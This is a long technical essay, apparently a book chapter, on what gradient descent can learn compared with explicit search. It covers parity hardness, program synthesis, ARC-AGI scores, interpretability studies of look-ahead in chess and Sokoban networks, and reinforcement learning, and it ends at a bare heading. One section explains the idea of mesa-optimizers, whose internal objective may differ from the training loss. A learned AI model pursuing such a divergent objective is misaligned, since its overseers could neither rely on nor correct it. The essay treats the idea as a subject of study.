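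Gaussian elimination, the school method for simultaneous equations, finds the right subset for any number of bits, using only slightly more examples than there are bits. A wrong subset gives the right label for a random input half the time, so it fits 60 random examples with probability 1/2<sup>60</sup>. If there are 2<sup>50</sup> wrong subsets, the chance that any of them fits all 60 examples is below one in a thousand.

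A plain search also works if the subset is small. A computer can list all 10 billion ten-bit subsets and test each against 45 examples. Elimination is much faster because it uses the problem's structure and has no branches to choose between, so it counts as search only in Newell and Simon's broad sense.

### Why the gradient carries so little information

In the parity problem, a nearly correct subset predicts the labels no better than guessing, because any two different subsets give labels that agree on exactly half of all inputs. If the correct subset has ten bits and a learner has found nine of them, its predictions are right half the time, because the missing bit is 1 as often as it is 0.

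In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues derived a limit on the gradient from this fact. For squared error, the derivative of the loss with respect to a weight is the average of (output − label) × (derivative of the output). Only the term containing the label depends on the hidden subset. With labels of +1 and −1, that term is the correlation between the label and the derivative of the output. The labels for different subsets are uncorrelated, so one function can't correlate strongly with many of them. The squares of its correlations add up to at most its own mean square. So with M possible subsets, the part of the gradient that depends on the subset is typically at most 1/√M of the size of the network's derivatives.

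| Hidden subset | Possibilities | Part of the gradient that depends on the subset |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bits out of 50 | 19,600 | At most about 1/140 |
| 10 bits out of 50 | 10 billion | At most about 1/100,000 |
| Any subset of 50 bits | 1.1 million billion | At most about 1/34,000,000 |

Averaging over N examples leaves a random error of about 1/√N on the same scale, so the error shrinks to the size of the signal only when N is close to M. In the last row, the signal is smaller than the rounding error of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The bound holds for every network design, so making the network deeper or wider doesn't help.

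Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer on random subsets. Accuracy after a given number of steps fell as they added bits, and at about 30 bits the networks did no better than chance.

The bound is an average over all subsets, so some particular subset could still be easy. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that no large subset is easy for a standard network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, trained from random starting weights with slight noise in each step. The number of steps needed to learn the label grows exponentially with the size of the subset, although a network with one more hidden neuron than there are bits in the subset could compute the label exactly. For networks of ordinary size, their proof covers only subsets of about a thousand bits or more, far larger than those on which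 experiments fail.

### Small subsets and hidden progress

Gradient descent can learn the parity of a small subset of bits. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network to compute the parity of two to four bits from inputs of at most 30. With a suitable step size, every kind reached 100 per cent accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. The number of steps needed grew roughly as a power of the input length, with a larger exponent for larger subsets.

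One of their examples uses a single ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1. Suppose the input is five bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two, which represents their parity. The loss is minus the label times the output. Its derivative is −0.1875 for each of the first two weights and +0.0625 for each of the other three. One gradient descent step therefore raises the two relevant weights and slightly lowers the rest, even though a single ReLU neuron can't compute the label.

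The difference arises because the neuron is active when most bits are positive. For a relevant weight, the derivative depends on how well that majority correlates with the other relevant bit. For an irrelevant weight, it depends on the majority's correlation with a product of three bits, which is weaker. With more bits, the difference shrinks, and the number of examples needed to detect it grows roughly as n<sup>k−1</sup> for k relevant bits out of n. Doubling n multiplies that number by 4 when three bits are relevant and by 512 when ten are.

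Accuracy stays near 50 per cent for most of training, then suddenly rises to 100. Barak and colleagues ruled out random guessing as the explanation. Random guessing would sometimes succeed almost at once, but none of a million runs did. Runs from the same starting weights took similar times even when they saw different examples. Widening the network, which would give a random search more guesses at once, stopped helping beyond a certain width. The weights on the relevant bits also grew steadily long before the accuracy changed.

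This is consistent with the limit on the gradient. For a subset of three bits out of 50, the signal can be as large as 1/140, which averaging can detect.

### A network that can imitate any learner

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved a theorem that seems to contradict the limit. If some algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size), then SGD can too, provided it trains a suitable network on one example at a time. The theorem covers parities of any size.

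The network's designers choose its wiring and starting weights so that it works as a computer, with SGD's updates storing examples in memory and carrying out the steps of a program such as Gaussian elimination. The designers don't need to know the hidden subset, but they do have to supply the learning method, which SGD only runs.

This is possible because the gradient from one example contains far more information than an average. Take the parity of two bits, again written as +1 and −1, and multiply each input by its label:

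| Input | Label | Label × input |
|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | +1 | (+1, +1) |
| (+1, −1) | −1 | (−1, +1) |
| (−1, +1) | −1 | (+1, −1) |
| (−1, −1) | +1 | (−1, −1) |

For a simple linear neuron that starts at zero, each update is one of these products times the step size. Each update identifies the input except for its sign, but the average of all four is (0, 0). Abbe and Sandon also proved that gradient descent on the full average, with a tiny amount of noise, can't learn parities in polynomial time, whatever the starting weights. This is consistent with their other theorem, which is about updates on single examples rather than averages.

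What SGD can learn also depends on the precision of its arithmetic. In a batch of 1,000 examples, each contributes a thousandth of the average gradient, and a computer that keeps enough digits can still recover the individual contributions. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) proves that SGD can imitate any method that learns from examples if its arithmetic is precise enough for the batch size. With coarser arithmetic, SGD can learn only what a method limited to noisy averages can learn.

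The older limits on learning from averages don't fully explain the failures of ordinary SGD, which also uses individual examples or small batches. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) analyses SGD on single examples without added noise. If the average gradient is nearly zero, the differences between examples dominate the updates, and the weights move almost like a random walk. With d inputs, their alignment with the relevant direction stays near 1/√d for a very long time. The proof covers many ordinary networks, but it requires that gradients not come mainly from rare, extreme values. It shows that two-layer networks trained this way can't learn certain periodic functions, a continuous version of parity, from any polynomial number of examples.

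### Wrong labels and intermediate answers

Gaussian elimination depends on correct labels. If 10 per cent of the labels are wrong, a batch of 50 examples has no errors with probability 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5 per cent, so we could try a few hundred batches and check each result. With 500 bits and batches of 500, the chance falls to about one in 10<sup>23</sup>. According to *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), the best known algorithm for noisy parity takes time 2<sup>O(d/log d)</sup> for d bits, only slightly better than exponential.

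*Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) points out that for parities on small subsets with noisy labels, every known algorithm has a running time whose exponent grows with the size of the subset. SGD has the same kind of running time in Barak and colleagues' experiments. So algebra has a large advantage over gradient descent only when the labels are exact. Averaging removes most of the information about a parity, but it also cancels random errors in the labels, which is useful for most real data.

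Parity also becomes much easier to learn if the examples include intermediate answers. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that a transformer can learn parity efficiently when it is trained to output the correct intermediate parities as well, because each step then combines only two bits. The LSTM that learned parity from two long examples similarly received a label after every bit.

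*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* reports the same effect with pictures. Each input was a set of small images of a line sloping up or down, and the label was the parity of the slopes. A network that was also given the slope of each line during training learned quickly. A network given only the final label learned much more slowly as the number of images grew, and with enough images it made no progress. The networks could recognise slopes and compute parities, but the final label gave almost no information about which slopes the network had got wrong.

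### Finding programs from examples

In *TERPRET*, Gaunt, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2016) compared gradient descent with search at finding a short program from at most 16 examples of its inputs and outputs, a task designed for search. They wrote each of 12 problems once, in a language called TerpreT, and automatically translated it for four solvers.

Using gradient descent on a program meant replacing every discrete choice with a mixture. An instruction might start as 60 per cent "add" and 40 per cent "copy", and the interpreter would run both and blend the results. Training adjusts the percentages, and if all goes well, each ends up at 0 or 100. SKETCH, one of the other solvers, uses constraint solving to fill in blanks in a program.

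| Program to find | Gradient descent: successful runs with the best settings | SKETCH: time |
|---|---|---|
| Invert bits on a Turing machine | 100% | 3 seconds |
| Subtract 1 on a Turing machine | 25% | 3 seconds |
| Circuit that adds three bits | None | 4 seconds |
| Circuit that adds two 2-bit numbers | None | 6 minutes |
| Find an item in a linked list | None | 92 minutes |

SKETCH solved all 12 problems within the four-hour limit. An SMT solver, the type of tool Bornholt used to train small networks, solved eight, and gradient descent solved six. Many gradient descent runs stopped at mixtures that didn't correspond to any program.

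A further test, in which the task was to recover a string of bits from the parities of neighbouring pairs, shows how this happens. A person can guess the first bit and work out the others in turn. Gradient descent with default settings succeeded in every run for 4 bits, in 14 per cent of runs for 16 bits, and in none for 32. With the best settings, it succeeded in 80 per cent of runs for 64 bits, but in none for 128. Flipping every bit in a correct string leaves all the parities unchanged, so the flipped string is also a solution. If the left half of a string matches one solution and the right half matches the other, only one parity is wrong, but correcting it means flipping half the bits at once. Small steps can't easily do this, and the number of such traps grows exponentially with the length of the string.

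These results concern gradient descent applied directly to a program's instructions. Gaunt and colleagues suggested that machine learning could instead guide a conventional search. Language models now do this on a much larger scale. Gradient descent trains a model to write code, the model proposes whole programs, and a computer tests them on the examples.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The best-known contest between these approaches is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles devised by the researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule differs from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising old answers doesn't help.

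Chollet has long argued that networks trained by gradient descent mainly interpolate between cases they have seen. On this view, a solver facing a new rule needs a new program, which it should build from familiar pieces by discrete search and test on the examples. Chollet wants networks to guide the search because the number of possible programs grows too fast with length for blind search. With 100 basic grid operations, a computer can test all 100 million four-step programs, but there are 10<sup>20</sup> ten-step programs.

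In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, a system that uses evolutionary search without a neural network. It looks for programs that compress the examples well, using hand-written rules to suggest promising pieces. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, using about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle.

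Another approach is test-time training, which uses gradient descent to adjust a network on the example pairs of the puzzles it has to solve. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. The network learns a separate list of numbers for each puzzle, which in effect describes that puzzle's rule. The method scored 44 per cent on the first version of ARC-AGI and 7 per cent on the second.

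The third approach is to have language models write the programs. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which several copies of an open model independently write and test programs for a puzzle, and another stage inspects and revises their answers. The next table gives scores on ARC-AGI-2. The first and last rows for contest winners come from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the contest, and from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

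| System | Method | Score | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vakde's transformer | Test-time training from scratch | 7% | Not specified |
| AlexNot | Program search without a network | 13.33% | Public |
| NVARC, 2025 winner | Neural network | 24.0% | Private |
| AlexNot and NVARC together | Both | 31.53% | Contest leaderboard |
| Frieder's agents | Language models that write programs | 87.22% | Contest leaderboard |
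| Yi-Chia Chen's system, 2026 winner | Symbolic reasoning and adaptation to each puzzle, as Faisal describes the leading entries | 91.25% | Private |

The scores in the table come from different sets of puzzles, so small gaps mean little, but the rise from 24 to 91 per cent in a year was measured on the private puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report on the previous contest, describes the leading methods as refinement loops, which repeatedly revise a candidate in response to feedback. The candidate can be a program or a network's weights, so these loops aren't evidence for either side of the argument.

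The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small video games with no stated rules or goal. A score of 100 per cent means finishing every level in no more moves than people needed on their first attempt. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best verified score as 0.51 per cent in March 2026 and 7.78 per cent in July. GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent by September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In December, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score with the foundation's standard software, at 81.2 per cent.

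Zeng and colleagues changed only the software around the model. Their system has the model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33 per cent by itself and 95.35 per cent with this system. Retries raised the second score somewhat, because the system used a higher reasoning setting to replay any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, but they are unlikely to account for the 82-point gap.

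But language models don't always need this kind of explicit program search. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent with the standard software and 100 per cent with software that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

The results support Chollet's case for writing and testing programs, and the successful systems combine networks and search much as Chollet recommended. But the networks generate most of the good candidates. AlexNot had an explicit test and a fast search, yet it solved fewer than one puzzle in seven.

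### Where no one can list the programs

Gradient descent works well in vision, language and protein structure, where program search has produced nothing comparable. Gaunt and colleagues themselves said that ordinary source code is unlikely to suit an image classifier. A program that recognises cats, cars and a thousand other things in photographs is probably far too long to find by listing candidates, if only because it has to record what they all look like.

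A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. AlphaFold, a network that Google DeepMind trained by gradient descent on known structures, predicts many of these shapes about as accurately as laboratory experiments measure them. No one has found a short program that does the same.

Parity is a problem for the claim that networks learn whatever is simple. It is far simpler than protein folding by the usual measure, the length of the shortest description. Specifying which ten of the 50 input bits are in the subset takes 34 bits, and the rest of the program is a short loop. Parity also needs only a small circuit. If simplicity explains what gradient descent can learn, it must mean something other than a short program or a small circuit.

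| Property | Parity of 10 bits out of 50 | Protein structure |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest known description | Very short | Long |
| Effect of changing one relevant input | Always reverses the answer | Often small |
| Value of a nearly correct solution | None | High |

A function's sensitivity to changes in its input may predict whether gradient descent can learn it better than its length does. Changing one pixel rarely turns a picture of a cat into one of a dog, and replacing one amino acid often leaves a protein's overall shape intact. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* uses a related condition, low frequency, which roughly means that the output changes slowly as the input changes. A parity of k bits violates this condition as badly as possible, since it has no correlation with any polynomial of degree below k. But networks also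 learn addition modulo 113, where raising either number by 1 always changes the answer. Sensitivity therefore depends on how the network represents its inputs, and training can change that representation.

The last row of the table may matter more. A network that predicts half of a protein correctly has a lower loss than one that predicts none of it, so gradient descent can improve one part at a time. The network can learn common local shapes, such as helices, before it learns how distant parts of the chain fit together. For the same reason, the sum x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>x<sub>3</sub> is easier to learn than its last term alone.

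Natural proteins may also be unusually easy cases, because evolution favours chains that fold reliably, while a random chain of amino acids usually has no single stable shape. A hidden subset of random bits has not been selected to be easy to find, and nothing about it makes partial solutions useful.

Barzilai and Shamir use the information exponent k*, which is roughly the lowest degree of pattern that correlates with the correct output. For a broad set of networks with d inputs, they prove that SGD needs at least about d<sup>k*−1</sup> examples when k* is 2 or more. To calculate k*, we need a formula for the function the network has to learn. We have one for parity, but not for protein folding or recognising a cat. For those tasks, the main evidence that the exponent is low is that gradient descent succeeds, so using the exponent to explain that success is circular.

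## Can a fitted network carry out a search of its own?

Each step inside a neural network is almost as simple as evaluating a fitted line, which involves no search. But many layers together can carry out an algorithm, as when a transformer does modular addition by treating numbers as positions on a circle. That algorithm could also be a search. If good answers depend on looking ahead, the function that best fits the examples may be one that looks ahead.

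The puzzle with the numbers 0 to 9 shows how a fitted network could carry out a search. Each move adds 1 or squares the number and keeps the last digit, and the goals are 6 and 7. Suppose we train a network to give the distance from each number to the nearest goal. It could memorise the ten answers, or it could use four layers of fixed arithmetic to carry out a blind search backwards from the goals. The first layer marks 4 and 5, which are one move from a goal. The second marks 2, 3 and 8, which are one move from 4. The third marks 1, and the fourth marks 0 and 9.

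Memorising is easier for this puzzle. Chess has far too many positions to memorise, so a network needs rules of thumb, some way of looking ahead, or both.

### What would count as a search

Inner search is a search that the trained network itself carries out while it computes an answer. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines a related idea more strictly. It calls a system an optimizer if the system searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimizer by this definition. If it produces a network that is also an optimizer, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimizer. A mesa-optimizer's objective could differ from the training loss, which is why the idea matters in arguments about AI risk.

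The definition concerns what happens inside a system, not how well it performs. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer searched for a way to do that. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues could point to networks that planned, but the networks' designers had built the planning in.

A network can also represent its future moves without comparing alternatives. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues therefore distinguish a plan from a search in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). A plan is a sequence of future actions. A search generates several plans, or parts of plans, predicts their outcomes and selects the one with the highest value.

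### Chess with no search program attached

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million weights to imitate Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches through possible continuations. They took positions from 10 million human games and gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds to evaluate each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, which the transformer learned to predict. To choose a move, a simple program runs the transformer on every legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate, without examining the opponent's replies.

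The transformer reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. The next table compares it with other engines, including Leela Chess Zero, which normally combines a network with a search program. The table's ratings come from games between the engines, so they aren't comparable with the 2895 rating.

| Player | Search program | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
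| Transformer trained on Stockfish's estimates | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela's move-choosing network alone | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela with search | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so the transformer had not memorised the answers. In games, when its five best moves all had an estimated winning chance above 99 per cent, it sometimes switched between different ways of winning without finishing the game. If Stockfish also evaluated such a position as won, Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to choose among the five moves.

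If each layer carried out one step of a search, deeper networks should play better. Ruoss and colleagues compared smaller networks that had equal numbers of weights but different depths. The network with 2 layers solved 55 per cent of the puzzles, the one with 4 layers solved 41 per cent, and those with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved between 79 and 82 per cent. Depth helped up to a point, but the extra layers could have helped the networks recognise more complex patterns, as Newell and Simon's chess masters do, rather than search.

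### Future moves inside Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the internal workings of Leela's move-choosing network with the search program switched off. The network is a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate list of internal values for each of the 64 squares. The study used 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not.

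In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, the values for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. To test this, Jenner and colleagues used activation patching:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability of the correct first move.
2. Run it on a slightly altered position, for example one with a piece removed, in which the first move no longer works.
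3. Run it on the original puzzle again, but replace the values for one square in one layer with those from the altered position.
4. Measure how far the probability of the correct move falls.

At layer 10, replacing the values for the square of the third move (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Replacing the values for the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, reduced the log odds by 0.55 on average, which would lower 50 per cent to about 37 per cent.

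They also found a component in layer 12 that passes information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero had an effect large enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less. Setting the component's other 4,095 numbers to zero had much less effect. A simple probe could identify the third move from the network's internal values with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a network with random weights.

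This is strong evidence that the network uses future moves to choose the present one, at least in difficult puzzles. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they didn't test whether the network compares alternatives.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested whether a network weighs alternative lines, using 609 puzzles with two roughly equal options. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, as we would expect if it weighed both. Cruz also found effects from the fifth move and weak ones from the seventh.

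However, the strength of these effects depended on which squares the moves shared. The component in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the square of the first move and the third move went elsewhere. A general search would not need to depend on shared squares in this way. Cruz acknowledges that the results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### When habit overrides look-ahead

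*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, revised 2026) works out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the network would have chosen the correct move after an earlier layer but chose a different one after the final layer. The signs of look-ahead were still present in these puzzles, though somewhat weaker.

The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87 per cent of these puzzles, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that it had learned to prefer safety. When they shifted the values in layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved.

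Leela's network learns to match the results of a search program. Sandmann and colleagues ran that program on the 8,648 puzzles, and on average it gave 93.1 per cent of its weight to the correct move, so the training target was right and doesn't explain the network's wrong moves. Cautious moves usually work in ordinary positions, and the network seems to have learned to prefer them even where they don't. So even if we find a look-ahead algorithm in a network, we can't assume that it determines the answer.

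### Plans for pushing boxes

The most detailed evidence of inner search comes from studies of a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The network has three layers, which run three times before each move, and it keeps its internal values from one move to the next. It learned to play through reinforcement learning, with no built-in simulator of the game.

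*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used probes to predict, from a network's internal values, the direction in which it would later push a box from each square. Together these directions formed routes from boxes to targets. The experimenters then edited the values to favour a longer route over the network's usual shorter one. Depending on the layer edited, the network took the longer walking route in 90 to 99 per cent of levels and the longer box-pushing route in 56 to 81 per cent. Random edits of similar size succeeded in 28 to 34 per cent and 4 to 32 per cent, respectively.

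The plans also improve with time. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that six extra steps of computation before the first move raised the success rate by 4.7 per cent. The network had learned to gain time by walking in circles before it pushed a box, and its plans changed 60 per cent faster while it did so. But the researchers found no sign that the network assigned values to competing plans, and they concluded, with low confidence, that it didn't search.

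*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, traced how the plans form. The network keeps several maps of the board, each for one direction of movement. A high value for a square on the "right" map means that a box on that square will move right. The learned weights extend these routes square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. At a wall the values turn negative, and the same weights carry the negative values back along the route and erase it so that another route can replace it, which is a form of backtracking.

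If two routes leave the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains active. When the researchers cut the connections between the maps for two directions, both routes stayed active. Erasing the stored values in the 59 maps that hold routes reduced the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while erasing those in the other 37 maps reduced it by 10.5 per cent.

The procedure can also extend to boards larger than the 10-by-10 ones the network trained on, whereas a collection of memorised layouts would not. Strengthening the route-extending weights by a factor of 1.4 let the network solve a 40-by-40 level.

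Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer. It has most parts of a state-space search, including positions, allowed moves, a goal and a way to abandon dead ends. Its objective is less clear, because the values on the maps don't represent a route's length, even though the training reward penalised every step. The network mostly picks short routes because they connect a box to its target sooner. It is debatable whether this counts as an explicitly represented objective, so the network fits the ordinary idea of search better than it fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

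The network's design also suits the task, because each square of the board has its own place in the network. Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in a general environment.

### Finding a path through a graph

Large language models are transformers, which don't repeat their layers in this way. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) tested whether small transformers could learn to search. Each input listed one-way connections between points, along with a start and a goal. The transformer had to name the next point on a path to the goal.

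The training examples mattered a great deal. In randomly generated graphs, the goal is usually only one or two steps away, and transformers trained on them did badly on longer paths. Saparov and colleagues generated examples in which different amounts of look-ahead were equally common and shortcuts gave no advantage. After training on 883 million of these, a six-layer transformer became almost perfect on graphs of up to 41 points.

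The transformer had learned to work on the whole graph at once. For each point, it stores a set of points reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets. If 1 leads to 3 and 3 leads to 5, the next layer records that 1 leads to 5. In the ideal case, each merge doubles the distance covered, so sets that start with points one step away cover eight steps after three merges. Following the path one step at a time would take eight layers. This resembles the layered calculation for the number puzzle more than a person's search through a maze, because the transformer doesn't try one route and then another.

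The task became harder for transformers to learn as the graphs grew, and adding parameters didn't help. Saparov and colleagues concluded that larger transformers won't learn to search robustly through standard training. Their experiments used small models trained only on this task, so the conclusion may not hold for large language models. The experiments still show that a network may be able to represent a search that gradient descent fails to find.

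A network can succeed at path finding without a search. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on grids but poor generalisation on graphs made of separate chains. A likely reason is that points on a grid have simple coordinates. If every connection leads right or up, for example, we can tell whether one point leads to another by comparing their coordinates, without following any path.

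### Searching in writing

A transformer with 15 layers performs 15 rounds of computation each time it runs, however many steps a problem needs. Merging sets gets more out of each round, but not every problem allows such a shortcut. The Sokoban network can get more rounds by waiting. A language model runs again for every token it writes and can use everything it has written so far, so a 15-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can perform up to 15,000 rounds in sequence.

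The text also serves as a memory of failed attempts. Starting from 3 in the number puzzle, a model could write that squaring gives 9, that 9 leads only to 0 and 1, and that neither is a goal. It could then return to 3, add 1 to get 4, and square that to reach 6. If it couldn't go back, it would have to look ahead within a single run to avoid squaring 3. Saparov and colleagues cite a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that a transformer writing intermediate steps can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. In principle, such a transformer can therefore carry out any search that a computer can.

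But the proof doesn't show that they will learn to do so through training. Saparov and colleagues also trained transformers to write out a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before returning to try another. The transformers learned this more easily and needed only a fixed number of layers, but they still struggled on larger graphs.

Large models benefit from written reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, did better on the ARC-AGI-3 games when it could keep its reasoning between moves. Bush and colleagues point to DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 language model that learned through reinforcement learning to notice and correct mistakes in its reasoning. Neither result establishes that the models search systematically. A systematic search keeps track of the options it has ruled out and eventually covers the rest, while a model that revises its work may repeat a dead end or never consider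 the right branch. A high score isn't enough to show that a model searched systematically, because a model with good first guesses may need little search.

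## Does reinforcement learning turn training into a search?

Most of the networks described so far learned from examples that people collected before training. In reinforcement learning, the system produces its own examples. It takes actions, receives a reward that measures how well they turned out, and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that did well. The part of training that most resembles a search is exploration, in which the system tries actions whose results it can't yet predict.

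### What the system tries limits what it learns

Suppose a robot moves left or right along a corridor of four squares and gets a reward of 1 for entering the fourth. Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method, keeps a table with a row for each square and a column for each move. Each entry estimates the future reward from making that move from that square, and rewards count for 10 per cent less with each step of delay. All the entries start at zero.

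If the robot happens to step right from square 3, the entry for that move becomes 1. The next time it steps right from square 2, the entry for that move becomes 0.9, because the move leads to a square with a move worth 1. The entry for stepping right from square 1 later becomes 0.81. The robot can then reach the reward by always making the move with the highest entry. If it had never stepped right from square 3, every entry would have stayed at zero, however long it trained.

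Q-learning systems explore by making a random move some of the time. This works poorly when rewards are far away. If a game gives a reward only after one particular sequence of 20 moves, with four options each time, random play finds it about once in a trillion attempts. The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge is notorious for this problem. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (Hosu and Rebedea, 2016) reports better results on it from starting the system at points human players had already reached.

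### Replacing the table with a network

In *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, Davis uses Atari games to explain the role of function fitting in reinforcement learning. Six numbers describe the state of Pong: one for the position of each paddle, two for the ball's position and two for its velocity. The same combination almost never occurs twice, so a table of past experience would be useless. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) instead used a neural network to estimate the value of every move from the last four screen images. Because the network gives similar estimates for similar screens, it can apply past experience to states it has never seen exactly. Davis finds this less mysterious than the headlines about digital brains suggest, since a fitted function has simply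 replaced a table.

That is a fair account of how the system works, but replacing the table with a fitted function was not new. Mnih and colleagues note that researchers commonly did this, and that the program TD-Gammon had reached a superhuman level at backgammon with a small network two decades earlier. The advance was making a deep network learn from raw pixels. With the same design and settings for all seven games, the network beat earlier methods on six and a human expert on three.

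The loss is the squared difference between the network's estimate for a move and a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next move. Gradient descent lowers this loss in the usual way, but the target depends partly on the network's own estimates, so it shifts as the weights change. The estimates also affect which examples the network gets. If "left" has the highest estimate, most new examples come from the left side of the screen, and they change if "right" overtakes it. This feedback can trap the weights at a poor setting or make them diverge. To reduce it, Mnih and colleagues stored the last million steps of play and trained on random samples from them.

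### The policy gradient

Language models usually learn by another method, the policy gradient, which changes the probabilities of answers directly. Let π(a) be the probability that the model gives answer a, and R(a) the reward for that answer. The average reward is

J = Σ<sub>a</sub> π(a) × R(a)

To raise J, we need its derivative with respect to each weight w. Adding up R(a) × dπ(a)/dw over every possible answer would take forever. But the derivative of log π(a) is the derivative of π(a) divided by π(a), so we can rewrite the sum as

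dJ/dw = Σ<sub>a</sub> π(a) × R(a) × (d log π(a)/dw)

This is an average over answers drawn from the model, so we can estimate it by sampling some answers, multiplying each one's derivative by its reward, and taking the mean.

Pretraining and the policy gradient both move the weights along the derivative of log π(a), where a is a piece of text. In pretraining the text comes from the training data, while in reinforcement learning the model generates it and the reward scales the update. If the reward is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, each step fits the model to its own right answers. Reinforcement learning therefore searches over behaviour, but it still updates the weights by fitting.

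This search is slow when the model rarely gives the right answer. Suppose a model has a single weight w and gives the right answer with probability p = 1/(1 + e<sup>−w</sup>). The derivative of log p with respect to w is 1 − p, and only right answers are rewarded, so the average update is proportional to p(1 − p). That is 0.25 when p is one half, 0.0099 when p is one in a hundred, and about a millionth when p is one in a million.

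GRPO, a reinforcement learning method used in post-training, weights each answer by comparing it with other answers to the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one answer out of eight is right, that answer gets a weight of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model therefore learns nothing from the hardest problems. If the model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, 92 per cent of groups of eight will contain no right answer.

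### One attempt and 256 attempts

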